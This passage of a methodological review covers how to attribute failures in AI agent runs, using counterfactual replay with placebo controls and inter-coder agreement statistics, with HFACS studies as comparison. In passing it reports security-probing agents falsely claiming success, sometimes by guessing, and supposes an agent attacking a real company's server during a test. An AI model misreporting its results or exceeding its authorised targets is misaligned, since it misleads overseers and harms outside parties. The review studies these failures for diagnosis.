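
The chance of success can also be much higher than 6.9%. When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at random steps and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. For a step with that rate, the any-of-five rule would assign blame wrongly about 80% of the time. The average error rate over many runs would be lower, because some runs recover easily and others rarely do.

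The necessary control is to replay the original action at the same step, as often as the replacement, and to credit the repair only with the difference. Canale and Soulis call the control a paired placebo and the difference causal repair:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

The researchers tested this on runs in which an agent did office work for a simulated online shop. They kept 62 failures that recurred reliably. For each one, a second model read the whole run and named a step and a replacement action. The researchers then continued the run from that step five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. They removed most free text from the replacement so that the second model could not pass the agent a plan. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. Replaying the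 agent's own action at random steps scored −0.6, close to the expected zero.

One run shows why the control has to restart from the same step as the correction. The agent had calculated compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models replaced the email, and for each of them four or five of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. All five of its continuations failed, whereas three of five succeeded with the original refund. The agent's success rate without a correction therefore differed between adjacent steps, though with only five continuations from each, the difference may be luck.

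Five continuations are usually too few to show whether a repair changed the outcome of an individual run. If the repair made no difference, a gap as large as four successes against one, in either direction, could still arise by chance up to about 11% of the time. Averages over many runs are more reliable than the result for any single run.

Successful runs can also fail by chance when rerun. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. An experiment that inserts an error into a successful run therefore needs a control too, because the run might have failed without the error. This risk should be smaller when most of the run stays fixed.

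A rerun may even succeed with the original fault still in place. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. On a rerun they still lacked the data but answered 30%, with a note that the figure was based on general weather patterns. The answer was correct, and the grader accepted it.

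Targeted repairs seem to succeed more often than chance alone would explain. When Luan and colleagues intervened once at a step with visible symptoms and gave advice suited to those symptoms, 20.2% of the failed runs succeeded, compared with 3.7% for a single intervention at a random step. The random interventions came without the advice, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of step and how much from the advice.

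### Cause and co-occurrence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that coders cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it by reading a finished transcript. Suppose a coder notices that runs with many early errors tend to fail, and labels those runs "accumulated errors". The early errors may have misled the agent. But a hard task could have produced both the errors and the failure, or the length of the history could have caused the failure whatever it contained. The transcripts might look the same in all three cases, so the label could be wrong even if coders agreed perfectly.

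Their proposed test is to freeze a run partway through and continue it with different versions of the history. One version corrects the errors. Another replaces them with harmless text of the same length, to test whether length alone is the problem. A third keeps the errors but attributes them to someone else, and a fourth adds errors to a clean history. In an experiment they cite, moving a wrong claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, tool or memory made the model 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it explicitly.

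Editing an agent's history does not undo the agent's changes to its environment. In the Alex Turner run, a researcher could delete the renaming from the history, but the staff directory would still list two Alex Turners. The agent would face a situation that the edited history could not have produced. To measure the full effect of the renaming, the researcher would have to restart the run from before it happened, or repair both the directory and the history.

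Pakhomov and Nijkamp are right that a transcript can't show what would have happened without the labelled cause. It can rule out some explanations, though. For example, a complete saved input rules out lost context. They also accept labels from a method that has been checked against replayed cases and has a reported error rate. A team could therefore replay a representative sample of failures, measure how often the replays confirm the transcript labels, and use transcript labels for the rest. Without such a check, labels may reflect how a benchmark was built, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with the safety benchmark ActBench.

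### The replay certificate

A replay is informative only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when nobody changes anything. They show why with an experiment in which tools failed at random. A fixed script replaced the model, so any difference came from the restoration.

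The researchers saved 24 states, restored each one five times and compared the results with the live run. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved files were byte-for-byte identical, but they left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after a restoration. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

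Comparing the copies to each other would have missed this error because they all shared it. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the script retried each call until it succeeded, so the grades never changed. A model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure, but the experiment did not measure that.

Exact agreement may be impossible when a model runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted service, and none of four comparable replies matched, whereas all 34 matched on a setup they controlled. For hosted models, researchers can instead show that many restored runs and many live runs have similar distributions of results. Canale and Soulis meet part of the requirement by re-executing every recorded action and checking that each result matches exactly before changing anything. Their placebo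 then accounts for variation in the model's later replies.

### What a replay costs and what it can miss

Replay takes a lot of computing. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's study averaged 66 steps. Testing every step of such a run with five changed and five unchanged continuations would take 660 continuations, so in practice someone has to read the transcript and choose a few suspect steps. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents because continuations with a leading model would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computing. A run also can't be restored from its messages alone, so Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs. They had to collect new failures and build checkpoints into the agent software.

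The method is harder to use on reliable agents. Canale and Soulis ran a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 times on their tasks. Only three failures recurred reliably enough to be candidates. When the researchers restored those runs, 60% to 80% of continuations succeeded without any repair, so they discarded all three. A failure that happens once in twenty runs can still be serious, but detecting its cause by replay takes many more continuations.

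A researcher can restore an agent's files before a replay, but can't undo an email that a customer has read or a payment that another bank has accepted. Shah excludes real tools with side effects for this reason. A researcher can instead replay the run in a simulated environment, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches the real service. The Alex Turner run would suit replay, because the company was simulated from the start and a researcher could reset its staff directory.

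Even a repair that works every time may not correct the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Someone could make it read the policy or enter the right amount for it. Both repairs would earn full credit, but only the first corrects the original cause. The difference hardly matters to an operator who needs to fix this refund, but it matters to a developer who wants to prevent the next wrong one, because entering the correct amount once leaves the agent just as likely to skip the policy again. A codebook should therefore record the original cause and the effective repair in separate fields.

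Correcting the step where a failure began may not save the run, because a second fault may remain. A replay that still fails therefore shows only that correcting that step was not enough on its own, and the step may still have contributed to the failure.

### Testing an explanation of misconduct

Replay can also test claims about why a model behaved badly. Suppose an agent attacks an outside company's server during a security test, and a coder labels the incident "did not know the target was real". A researcher could restore the run to just before the attack, replace the server with a harmless copy, and let the agent continue many times. In half of the continuations, the researcher would first tell the agent that the company is real.

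If the agent attacked just as often after the researcher's message, the label would lose support, though the agent might not have believed the researcher. If it attacked much less often, the label would gain support, but the message might also have made the agent suspect a test.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can narrow down the possible causes of a failure, as the repeated waiting messages did in the Alex Turner run. The timing of the reasoning can also help locate where an error began. If an agent states a wrong assumption at step 3 and acts on it at step 12, a coder has reason to look for the origin at step 3 or earlier.

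An agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect the process behind its action, so it provides only hypotheses about the cause. A coder can check the stated reason against the saved inputs, and a researcher can test it by changing the condition the agent cited and replaying the step. For example, if an agent says it skipped a check because time was short, and that was the real reason, it should check more often when given more time.

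A coder can infer even less from an agent not mentioning a consideration. An agent that never mentions a deadline may still have cut a check short because of it. When a causal label relies on the agent's stated reasoning, coders should note this on the label until a replay or another part of the record supports it.

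## Agreement between coders and the record of accident coding schemes

Few teams can replay every failure, so most labels will still depend on someone's reading of the record. If another reader would have chosen a different label, a developer has little reason to act on the first one. Accident researchers study this problem by giving the same material to several coders and comparing their labels. They have tested HFACS, which sorts the causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels, more often than most schemes, but they still disagree about whether it produces enough agreement between coders.

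### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or the same coder on two occasions, assign the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels correctly describe the event. Reliable labels can still be invalid, because coders who share a mistaken belief can all assign the same wrong label.

Coders can agree on a label that doesn't explain why the failures happened. Ross and Plunkett (2004), in *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management*, describe a British train company whose drivers had passed 169 signals at danger in five years. The Class 156, a type of diesel train, had a high rate of these incidents for the distance it covered. Nobody could dispute which type of train was involved in an incident, so the label was about as reliable as a label can be. But when researchers asked drivers what was wrong with the Class 156, the drivers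 had no idea, and some praised its brakes.

The company was using its Class 156 trains on monotonous routes, where drivers found it harder to pay attention. Its records supported this explanation, because incidents with these trains more often involved starting against a red signal than sliding past one. Altering the trains could have cost a lot and probably would not have prevented any incidents.

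Reliability does limit validity, though. Suppose each run has one correct label and two coders agree on 60% of runs. At least one of them must be wrong about each of the other 40%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 60% + 40%/2 = 80%. It could be much lower, since they may both be wrong where they agree.

### Agreeing on which events to label

Before coders can label events, someone has to decide what counts as an event, a step called unitising. In the Alex Turner run, for example, this means deciding whether the waiting was one repetition or 81. Ross and Plunkett point out that people also set the boundary of what counts as an "incident". A company that raises its threshold will record fewer incidents without having changed how it works.

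Hollnagel and Amalberti, in their paper against the term "human error", report a field test of HERA, a scheme for classifying errors in air traffic management. Psychologists and air traffic controllers watched other controllers at work and recorded the errors they saw. Although the observers had trained together, the two professions recorded different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few errors appeared on both lists. The controllers who observed tended to attribute errors to working conditions, such as the interface or lack of time, while the psychologists tended to attribute them to mental processes, such as attention and memory.

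The controllers they had watched disagreed with both groups. They considered many of the supposed errors normal work, including deliberate ways of handling problems that the observers had not noticed or understood. The observers lacked a shared view of what the controllers should have been doing, so better definitions of the error categories would not have helped much.

Two coders can agree on how to label errors but disagree about which events are errors. Suppose each marks ten errors in a trajectory, and only four of these are the same. If they give those four the same labels, their agreement on labels is perfect, even though 12 of the 16 distinct errors were each marked by only one coder. A simple measure of agreement on events is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks, here 8/20, or 40%.

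Researchers can avoid part of the problem by defining the units before coding starts. If the codebook treats every step as a unit, coders label each step, including those with no error, and researchers can compare the labels directly. But one mistake may span several steps, and coders still have to decide whether to count it once or at every step.

### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

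Raw agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same label. Some agreement would occur even if they labelled at random, and Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if both coders assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

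Two coders might read 100 runs and decide whether a label applies to each. The table compares a common label with a rare one.

| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply it | 45 runs | 5 runs |
| Only the first coder applies it | 5 runs | 5 runs |
| Only the second coder applies it | 5 runs | 5 runs |
| Neither applies it | 45 runs | 85 runs |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
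| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Each coder applies the common label to half the runs. By chance they would both apply it in 0.5 × 0.5 of the runs and both withhold it in another 0.5 × 0.5, so *P*ₑ = 0.50 and

κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Each coder applies the rare label to only a tenth of the runs, so *P*ₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The rare label's kappa is also much less certain. With 100 runs, a rough 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.92 for the common label and 0.12 to 0.77 for the rare one.

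Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) lists several extensions to larger groups, of which Fleiss' kappa is the best known. For each item, the measure calculates the share of coder pairs that agree. If three of five coders choose "omission" and two choose "repetition", four of the ten possible pairs agree. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all items and then corrects for chance, using the whole group's labels to estimate how often each label occurs. In its usual form, it requires the same number of labels for every item.

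Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders and tolerates missing labels, which is useful when each coder reads only some of the runs. It compares observed with expected disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Alpha can also give more weight to larger disagreements, so if coders rate severity as minor, moderate or severe, a disagreement between minor and severe can count for more than one between neighbouring ratings. When labels are unordered and no ratings are missing, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical except in very small samples.

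These statistics spread partly because researchers could not otherwise compare their results. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged researchers who code conversations to adopt kappa because they were using several measures that were hard to interpret or compare.

Interpreting kappa and alpha depends on convention. Krippendorff considers values of at least 0.80 reliable and those from 0.667 to 0.80 good enough for tentative conclusions. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls everything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", including a result of 0.67, which barely meets Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

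### The dispute over rare labels

Critics of chance correction object that kappa can fall even when coders are no less accurate. Suppose two coders work independently, and each applies a label to 90% of the runs it fits and 10% of the runs it doesn't. The table shows how kappa changes as the label becomes rarer.

| Runs that deserve the label | Raw agreement | Kappa | Applied labels that are correct |
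|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 8% |

The coders are equally skilled in every row, so critics can fairly attribute the fall in kappa to the sample. For the same reason, kappas from two sets of runs aren't comparable if the label is common in one and rare in the other. Critics add that kappa's correction for chance agreement assumes random guessing, and real coders rarely guess.

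A defender of kappa can point to the last column, where only 1% of runs should get the label. There, 92% of the labels that the coders apply are wrong, and a reader could not tell this from the raw agreement of 82%. Kappa's warning is useful to anyone who wants to act on the labels.

Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004), in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, identify correction coefficients as one of three problem areas in measuring consensus, along with correlations and the way researchers calculate and report agreement. Wallace and Ross, in *Taxonomic Output Validity*, consider the common coefficients problematic and prefer simple conditional probabilities. For the rare label in the 100 runs, these would be:

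- When one coder applied the label, the other did so too in 5 of 10 runs (50%).
- When one coder withheld it, the other did so too in 85 of 90 runs (94%).

For the common label, both figures are 90%. The rare label's percentages are easier to understand than its kappa of 0.44, and they show that the coders agree on when the label is absent but not on when it is present. However, the percentage for presence also tends to fall as a label becomes rarer. The safest practice is to publish the four counts for each label so that readers can calculate whichever measure they trust.

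Correlation is a worse measure of agreement, because it compares totals and ignores individual cases. Ross and Plunkett cite two sets of root-cause codes that had a correlation of 0.84, although the coders agreed on only 42% of the cases. Two coders could even each label 40 of 100 runs "planning", 30 "memory" and 30 "tool use" without agreeing on a single run. Their totals would match exactly, but a developer fixing one of the runs would get a different diagnosis from each coder.

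### HFACS with prepared statements

The test of HFACS with the most coders is a dissertation, Ergai (2013), *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. In it, 125 safety professionals who had just completed a two-day course on the scheme classified 95 short statements of causes, five for each category. Ergai had extracted the statements from real accident reports, so the coders did not have to find the causes themselves. Ten students had tried out the statements twice, and Ergai reworded those they found ambiguous or mostly got wrong.

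Under these favourable conditions, pairs of coders agreed on the level 85% of the time (alpha 0.79) and on the category 69% of the time (alpha 0.67). When 59 of them repeated the task two weeks later, agreement between coders was almost the same.

The average conceals wide differences between categories. Alpha was 0.82 for both "physical environment" and "failed to correct a known problem". The five lowest values were:

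- decision errors: 0.46
- planned inappropriate operations: 0.49
- inadequate supervision: 0.51
- supervisory violations: 0.53
- skill-based errors: 0.56

Coders therefore had trouble telling skill-based errors from decision errors, which is roughly Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes. This affects one of the best-known HFACS findings. Ergai notes that studies in most industries have found that skill-based errors are the most common unsafe act, often followed by decision errors. Coders could agree that a front-line worker had erred and still disagree about which of these two categories applied.

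Some coders disagreed because they traced causes to different depths. One statement described a technical worker who lacked the skills for the job. Half the coders chose "physical/mental limitations", but 15% chose "inadequate supervision" and 16% chose "resource management". Ergai thinks the two smaller groups were coding the earlier decision to hire the worker. Other disagreements arose because some coders recorded an event's effect instead of the event itself. When a construction worker smoked marijuana on the job, half the coders recorded an exceptional violation, but nearly a third recorded the mental or physical state that would result.

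In other cases the statement did not contain enough information to choose a category. In one, a forklift tipped over because the driver had underestimated a container's weight. Most coders chose "perceptual error" and a fifth of them chose "decision error". Either could be right, depending on whether the driver misjudged the container by eye or made a bad plan, and coders could not determine which from the statement, however well trained they were.

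Ergai concluded that HFACS was reasonably reliable overall but that its unreliable categories were a "cause for considerable concern". Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), who published the study under the same title, concluded more simply that the scheme is reliable, though its training and implementation could be improved. The average reliability supports that conclusion, but an analyst counting decision errors needs the reliability of that specific category.

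### HFACS in conditions closer to real use

Other researchers have found much lower agreement. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested the scheme in Australian military air traffic control. Four controllers and three human factors specialists taught themselves from a workbook, then coded the findings in 14 incident reports. Expertise in human factors evidently did not improve agreement. According to Ergai's summary, agreement on the category was 36.1% among the controllers and 34.5% among the specialists. On the four broad levels, it was 64.8% and 56.4%.

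An earlier study by Olsen and Shorrock, which Ergai also summarises, used a version of HFACS adapted for the Australian Defence Force. Eleven controllers coded two incident reports and agreed on 39.9% of categories and 19.8% of finer codes. When four people recoded five reports after 4 to 20 months, they chose the same category as before only 36% to 46% of the time, which is similar to the rate of agreement between the controllers.

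The US military's version, DOD-HFACS, divides the categories into 147 fine codes. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense …* (O'Connor, 2008), 123 naval aviators used it to identify the causes of an accident from a written account, with 58 reading about an aeroplane accident and 65 about a helicopter accident. They were training as safety officers but had practised with the scheme for only two hours.

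O'Connor measured agreement on each code by comparing the variance of the coders' choices with that of random choices. For a yes-or-no choice, the measure is approximately

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of coders who chose the code. O'Connor's threshold of 0.6 therefore required about 89% of coders to make the same choice, whether they were choosing the code or rejecting it.

Seven codes for the aeroplane accident and ten for the helicopter accident were each chosen by at least half the coders. None of these 17 codes reached the threshold. The closest was inadequate command oversight, which 88% of coders chose and which scored 0.56. Of the codes that most coders rejected, 72% met the threshold for the aeroplane accident and 88% for the helicopter accident. Many of these were easy to reject, because a coder could dismiss dozens of codes at once if the weather was fine and nobody was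 ill.

O'Connor's threshold was strict, and 88% agreement on a cause is fairly high. But the aviators also compared poorly with experts. Two psychologists with experience of accident investigation agreed on 21 causes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators matched them more often than chance on only 15 of these 47 codes, and significantly less often than chance on 17. This comparison comes closer to testing validity than agreement among the aviators does, though the experts could have been wrong too.

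Overlapping definitions probably explain some of the disagreement. In DOD-HFACS, for example, the code "complacency" includes reduced attention due to overconfidence, but "overconfidence" is also a separate code. O'Connor thought at least a third of the scheme's codes could be removed.

High average agreement can hide disagreement about individual codes. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system used by trained raters*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) asked 22 military officers to classify the causes of an incident from an interview with someone involved. The mean Fleiss' kappa was 0.75, but at least half the group agreed on only 22.5% of the codes that officers selected as causes.

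The choice of statistic may explain this. O'Connor and colleagues call it Fleiss' kappa, but Ergai identifies it as a variant that assumes random coders would use every answer equally often. For a yes-or-no choice, this sets the agreement expected by chance at 0.5. The rare label in the 100 runs would then score 0.80 instead of 0.44, the same as the common label. A scheme with many irrelevant codes can therefore have a high average even when coders disagree about the causes that matter.

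### Burnham's letter and Shappell's reply

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. Most reported acceptable reliability, and the figures were higher when coders had more training, samples were larger and researchers had changed the scheme less. Wiegmann and Shappell developed the scheme, so they were reviewing tests of their own work.

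In a letter to the journal, Bruce Burnham of the US Air Force Safety Center objected that the review had listed three studies of the military version as finding it reliable, although their authors had attributed the good overall figures to codes that clearly did not apply (Burnham, 2017). Six of the 14 papers had specifically set out to test reliability, and by Burnham's count five of those found HFACS unreliable.

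Three of the dedicated tests studied the military version, DOD-HFACS, which has fine-grained codes. Of the other three, two found HFACS unreliable, and the third found it reliable but had only two coders. Burnham added that the US Air Force stopped coding ground accidents in Classes C and D, its less serious classes, in October 2015 because DOD-HFACS was unreliable.

In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argued that the fine codes are not part of HFACS. Organisations write them to suit their own work, he said, and the original scheme shouldn't be blamed if they write too many. He also attributed poor results to a lack of training, small numbers of accidents, and studies in which coders had to find the causes before classifying them. He thought it "imprudent" to drop the whole framework instead of reducing the 147 codes.

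This defends the 19 categories well against O'Connor's results, but not against Olsen's, since Olsen found low agreement on the categories themselves. It also leaves users to choose between agreement and detail. Coders agree best on the four broad levels, but "unsafe supervision" alone gives a safety officer little idea of what to change. O'Connor explains that the US military added fine codes because critics had found HFACS too coarse to identify specific problems or suggest remedies.

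Burnham's count is limited too, because it covers only the papers in the review and omits the 125-coder study, which is more informative than several small tests. Counting each study as reliable or unreliable also discards most of its information, since the same study can find good agreement on levels and poor agreement on categories.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the conditions of the main tests. Apart from O'Connor's threshold, the figures are raw agreement, without any correction for chance.

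| Study | Coders and training | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai | 125 professionals, two-day course | 95 prepared statements | 85% on levels, 69% on categories |
| Olsen | 7 controllers and specialists, workbook | Findings in 14 incident reports | 56–65% on levels, 35–36% on categories |
| Olsen and Shorrock | 11 controllers, varied training | 2 incident reports | 40% on categories, 20% on fine codes |
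| O'Connor | 123 aviators, two hours of practice | Account of one accident each | None of the 17 most-chosen codes reached the threshold |
| O'Connor and colleagues | 22 trained officers | Interview about one incident | Half or more agreed on 22.5% of selected codes |

Part of the difference is arithmetical. Coders who agree on a category also agree on the level that contains it, so merging categories can raise raw agreement but never lower it. Raw agreement should therefore be higher on four levels than on 147 codes, even if the coders are equally careful.

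Agreement also depends on whether coders have to find the causes themselves. If two coders both noticed 40% of the causes in a report and gave 69% of those the same category, they would find and label only about 28% of the causes in the same way. A test that gives coders prepared statements measures only the 69%. Ergai acknowledges this limit and recommends testing the identification of causes, their classification, and then both together.

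Prepared material can't fully explain the differences in agreement. Olsen's coders also worked from findings that someone had already identified, yet their agreement on categories was about half that of Ergai's coders. Ergai suggests that classroom teaching works better than a workbook. The teaching probably helped, but Ergai's statements were also short and had been through two rounds of testing. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training.

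Agreement also depends on who does the coding. In the developers' largest early test, which Ergai describes, five coders classified more than 6,000 causes from 2,500 aviation accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. O'Connor notes that most such tests compare pairs of specially trained coders, and recommends testing more of the people who will use the scheme. People who work together can develop shared habits that aren't in the codebook. At CIRAS, a confidential reporting system for the British railways, analysts discuss unresolved cases and repeat their reliability trials until agreement is satisfactory. This is a sensible way to prepare data, but the final agreement figure is weak evidence of how well a newcomer would apply the same codebook.

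Researchers who test a scheme they did not develop can still have a stake in a competing one. Shorrock, for example, had helped to develop another scheme, TRACEr. Tests of individual coders may underestimate agreement in practice, because a naval accident board includes a doctor, a maintenance officer and others who discuss the causes together. O'Connor did not know how that discussion would affect the coding.

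Supporters of HFACS can argue from this record that trained people apply the original scheme consistently when the facts are clear, and that most of the poor results came from poor training or from codes that others had added. Critics can reply that organisations seldom have clear facts, two days for training, or an unmodified scheme. Both readings fit most of the results, because supporters are describing how consistent coding can be under good conditions, while critics are describing what an organisation is likely to get.

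The critics' question matters more for most practical purposes. The evidence supports comparing the four levels when trained coders have worked from an agreed list of causes. It does not support ranking neighbouring categories, such as skill-based and decision errors, even with well-trained coders, and it gives little support to counts that untested coders have drawn from raw reports. O'Connor and colleagues recommend that organisations test a scheme with its intended users before adopting it widely. The US Department of Defense adopted its version in 2005, three years before O'Connor published what he called the first attempt to evaluate it.

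## Agreement between coders of agent runs

Developers of agent taxonomies have usually tested them sooner than the US Department of Defense tested its own. Most publish an agreement figure with the taxonomy, and several of these figures are above 0.8. But the coders are often the people who wrote the definitions, and the figures measure agreement on different things. Two coders may agree that an agent repeated itself but disagree about which step made the run fail, which agent was responsible, or what kind of mistake it was.

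Coders may even disagree about whether a run failed. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 360 runs by systems that probe computers for security weaknesses. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 met the criteria for the task. In the other 63, the evidence did not support the claim of success, sometimes because the system had guessed the answer. Anyone who coded only the runs that the systems reported as failures would have missed all 63.

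### Whether a failure mode occurred

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement on whether each of MAST's 14 failure modes occurred in a run. In each of three rounds of revision, three coders applied the list to five new runs. Their kappa was 0.24 in the first round, then 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two, after they had rewritten the list. Settling disagreements took about ten hours, on top of the coding. Kappa was 0.79 on runs from two other systems that had not been used to build the list.

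Cemri and colleagues give 0.88 as their main agreement figure and say it covers 15 runs. It matches the mean of the last two rounds (0.92 and 0.84), whereas the mean of all three rounds is 0.67. Leaving out the first round is reasonable because the list of failure types changed afterwards, but that reduces the sample to ten runs.

That is a small sample. With 14 modes, five runs give each coder 70 yes-or-no decisions. Cemri and colleagues also tested an automated coder on the last five runs, and its accuracy figures imply that the human coders had marked a mode as present in roughly 16% of decisions. Chance agreement would then be 0.16² + 0.84² ≈ 0.73, and a kappa of 0.84 would mean that two coders disagreed on about three of the 70 decisions. The standard error is approximately

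√(*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ)) / ((1 − *P*ₑ)√*n*) = √(0.957 × 0.043) / (0.269 × √70) ≈ 0.09,

which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.66 to 1. The true interval is probably wider, because the formula treats the 70 decisions as independent. A coder who misunderstands one run can get several of its modes wrong.

The sample also provides almost no information about rare modes. At 16%, ten runs contain about 22 labels. The four rarest modes made up less than 5% of all labels in the full collection, so the ten runs probably contained about one label from those four modes combined. In the large HFACS test, agreement varied widely between categories, and it could vary just as much here.

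More runs would narrow the interval but would not show whether other people can use the list. The three coders had spent ten hours working out what the modes meant, and some of what they learned may never have reached the written definitions. Outside coders could test this by labeling new runs with only the codebook. Agreement of about 0.8 would mean that the definitions are mostly sufficient, while 0.4 would mean that much of the original agreement depended on taking part in those ten hours of work. The test on further systems can't settle this, because it shows only whether the list suits new systems.

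### Which step and which agent

Coders for attribution benchmarks usually have to identify the one step that decided the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajErrBench, which contains 400 failed runs of airline and retail customer service, averaging 29 steps, and 86 failed programming runs from SWE-Bench Pro, averaging 120. Three coders from a pool of 20 labelled each run. The table gives Fleiss' kappa and, in brackets, the raw agreement between pairs of coders.

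| Label | Customer service | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | 0.91 (91.2%) | 0.67 (66.7%) |
| Phase: planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification | 0.73 (84.0%) | 0.42 (61.8%) |
| What the error contradicted: the task, earlier events or the step itself | 0.41 (68.9%) | 0.38 (52.4%) |

Agreement on the step was high for customer service runs and much lower for the longer programming runs, even though Qi and colleagues had removed the programming runs on which no two coders agreed.

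For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced developers to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step in 220 failed runs. Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so the step labels fell just short of Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Only one agent acts at each step, so coders who agree on the step also agree on the agent, but they can agree on the agent and still choose different steps. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because agreement can only be calculated for runs that at least two people labelled, and Chen and colleagues write that they distributed the runs evenly among the three coders.

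Benchmarks define the "decisive" step differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Who&When, whose definition Qi and colleagues adopt, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run, which here is the invention. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which is the missed check, because the run could still have recovered until then. Even perfectly reliable coders would label this run differently under the two definitions.

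### Every faulty step

In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues asked three computer science students to mark every error in 50 failed runs totaling 1,373 steps. The students' kappa was only 0.54, even though they had to tie each error to explicit evidence, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted tool result, and could not use their own knowledge of the task to fill gaps.

The three students found it even harder to say what became of an error. For every error except the decisive one, they recorded whether the agent later repaired it, it persisted, or it never mattered, as when an agent miscounts search results and then never uses the count. Kappa for this judgement was 0.38. Qi and colleagues say they kept a label only if all three students agreed, yet they publish a label for all 331 errors, which is impossible with agreement that low. Presumably the students settled their disagreements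 in some other way.

This low figure also matters for choosing the decisive step, because coders have to rule out errors that the agent repaired or that did no harm. Surprisingly, the coders of TrajErrBench agreed much better on the harder-sounding question, possibly because they had help, including draft answers from three models.

MP-Bench, from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives the most complete evidence of how experts differ when they have no such help. Its annotators were three hired experts with at least five years of experience in AI, selected through interviews and trial annotations. Each expert worked through all 289 runs alone, which took about 115 hours, and decided whether each step had contributed to the failure. For each step they marked, they also wrote down why and what the agent should have done.

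Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These percentages leave out every step that all three considered harmless, so they make the experts look further apart than a figure for all steps would. A fairer measure is how often a second expert backs up the first. For every 100 marked steps, the experts made about 160 marks, and

(3 × 16.2 + 27.8) / (3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 56.1) ≈ 48%.

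When one expert had marked a step, then, any given colleague had marked it too about half the time.

### What kind of failure

Barke and colleagues report the best agreement on categories. Three coders independently labelled 30 runs, with pairwise kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90 and a reported mean of 0.89. The coders measured agreement before they used their disagreements to sharpen the definitions, which is the right order. But all 30 runs came from the three settings in which the coders had built the nine categories, so this is another case of people testing a scheme they already knew well.

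The figures in TrajErrBench are far lower, although its coders had only three or four options for what an error contradicted. Qi and colleagues point out that at least two of the three coders agreed on this label in 98.2% of the customer service runs. That is less impressive than it sounds. In the final labels, 52.4% of errors contradicted the task, 46.3% contradicted earlier events and 1.3% contradicted the step itself. Three people who picked at random in those proportions would all differ only

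6 × 0.524 × 0.463 × 0.013 ≈ 2%

of the time, so they too would produce a majority in about 98% of runs.

The labels in both studies mostly describe what an agent did or which information it went against, so coders could agree on every label without agreeing on why the agent acted as it did.

### A second look at Who&When

Agreement figures show how coders compare with each other when they first label a run. Ma and colleagues instead went back to published labels, in 29 of the Who&When runs. They considered the labels uncertain in 14 of them, for one or more of three reasons:

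- **Several attempts.** In nine runs the agents had started again with a new plan, and each attempt had its own errors. In one run they first scrolled through a web page to find old entries and later tried a calendar. A single label had to cover four attempts.
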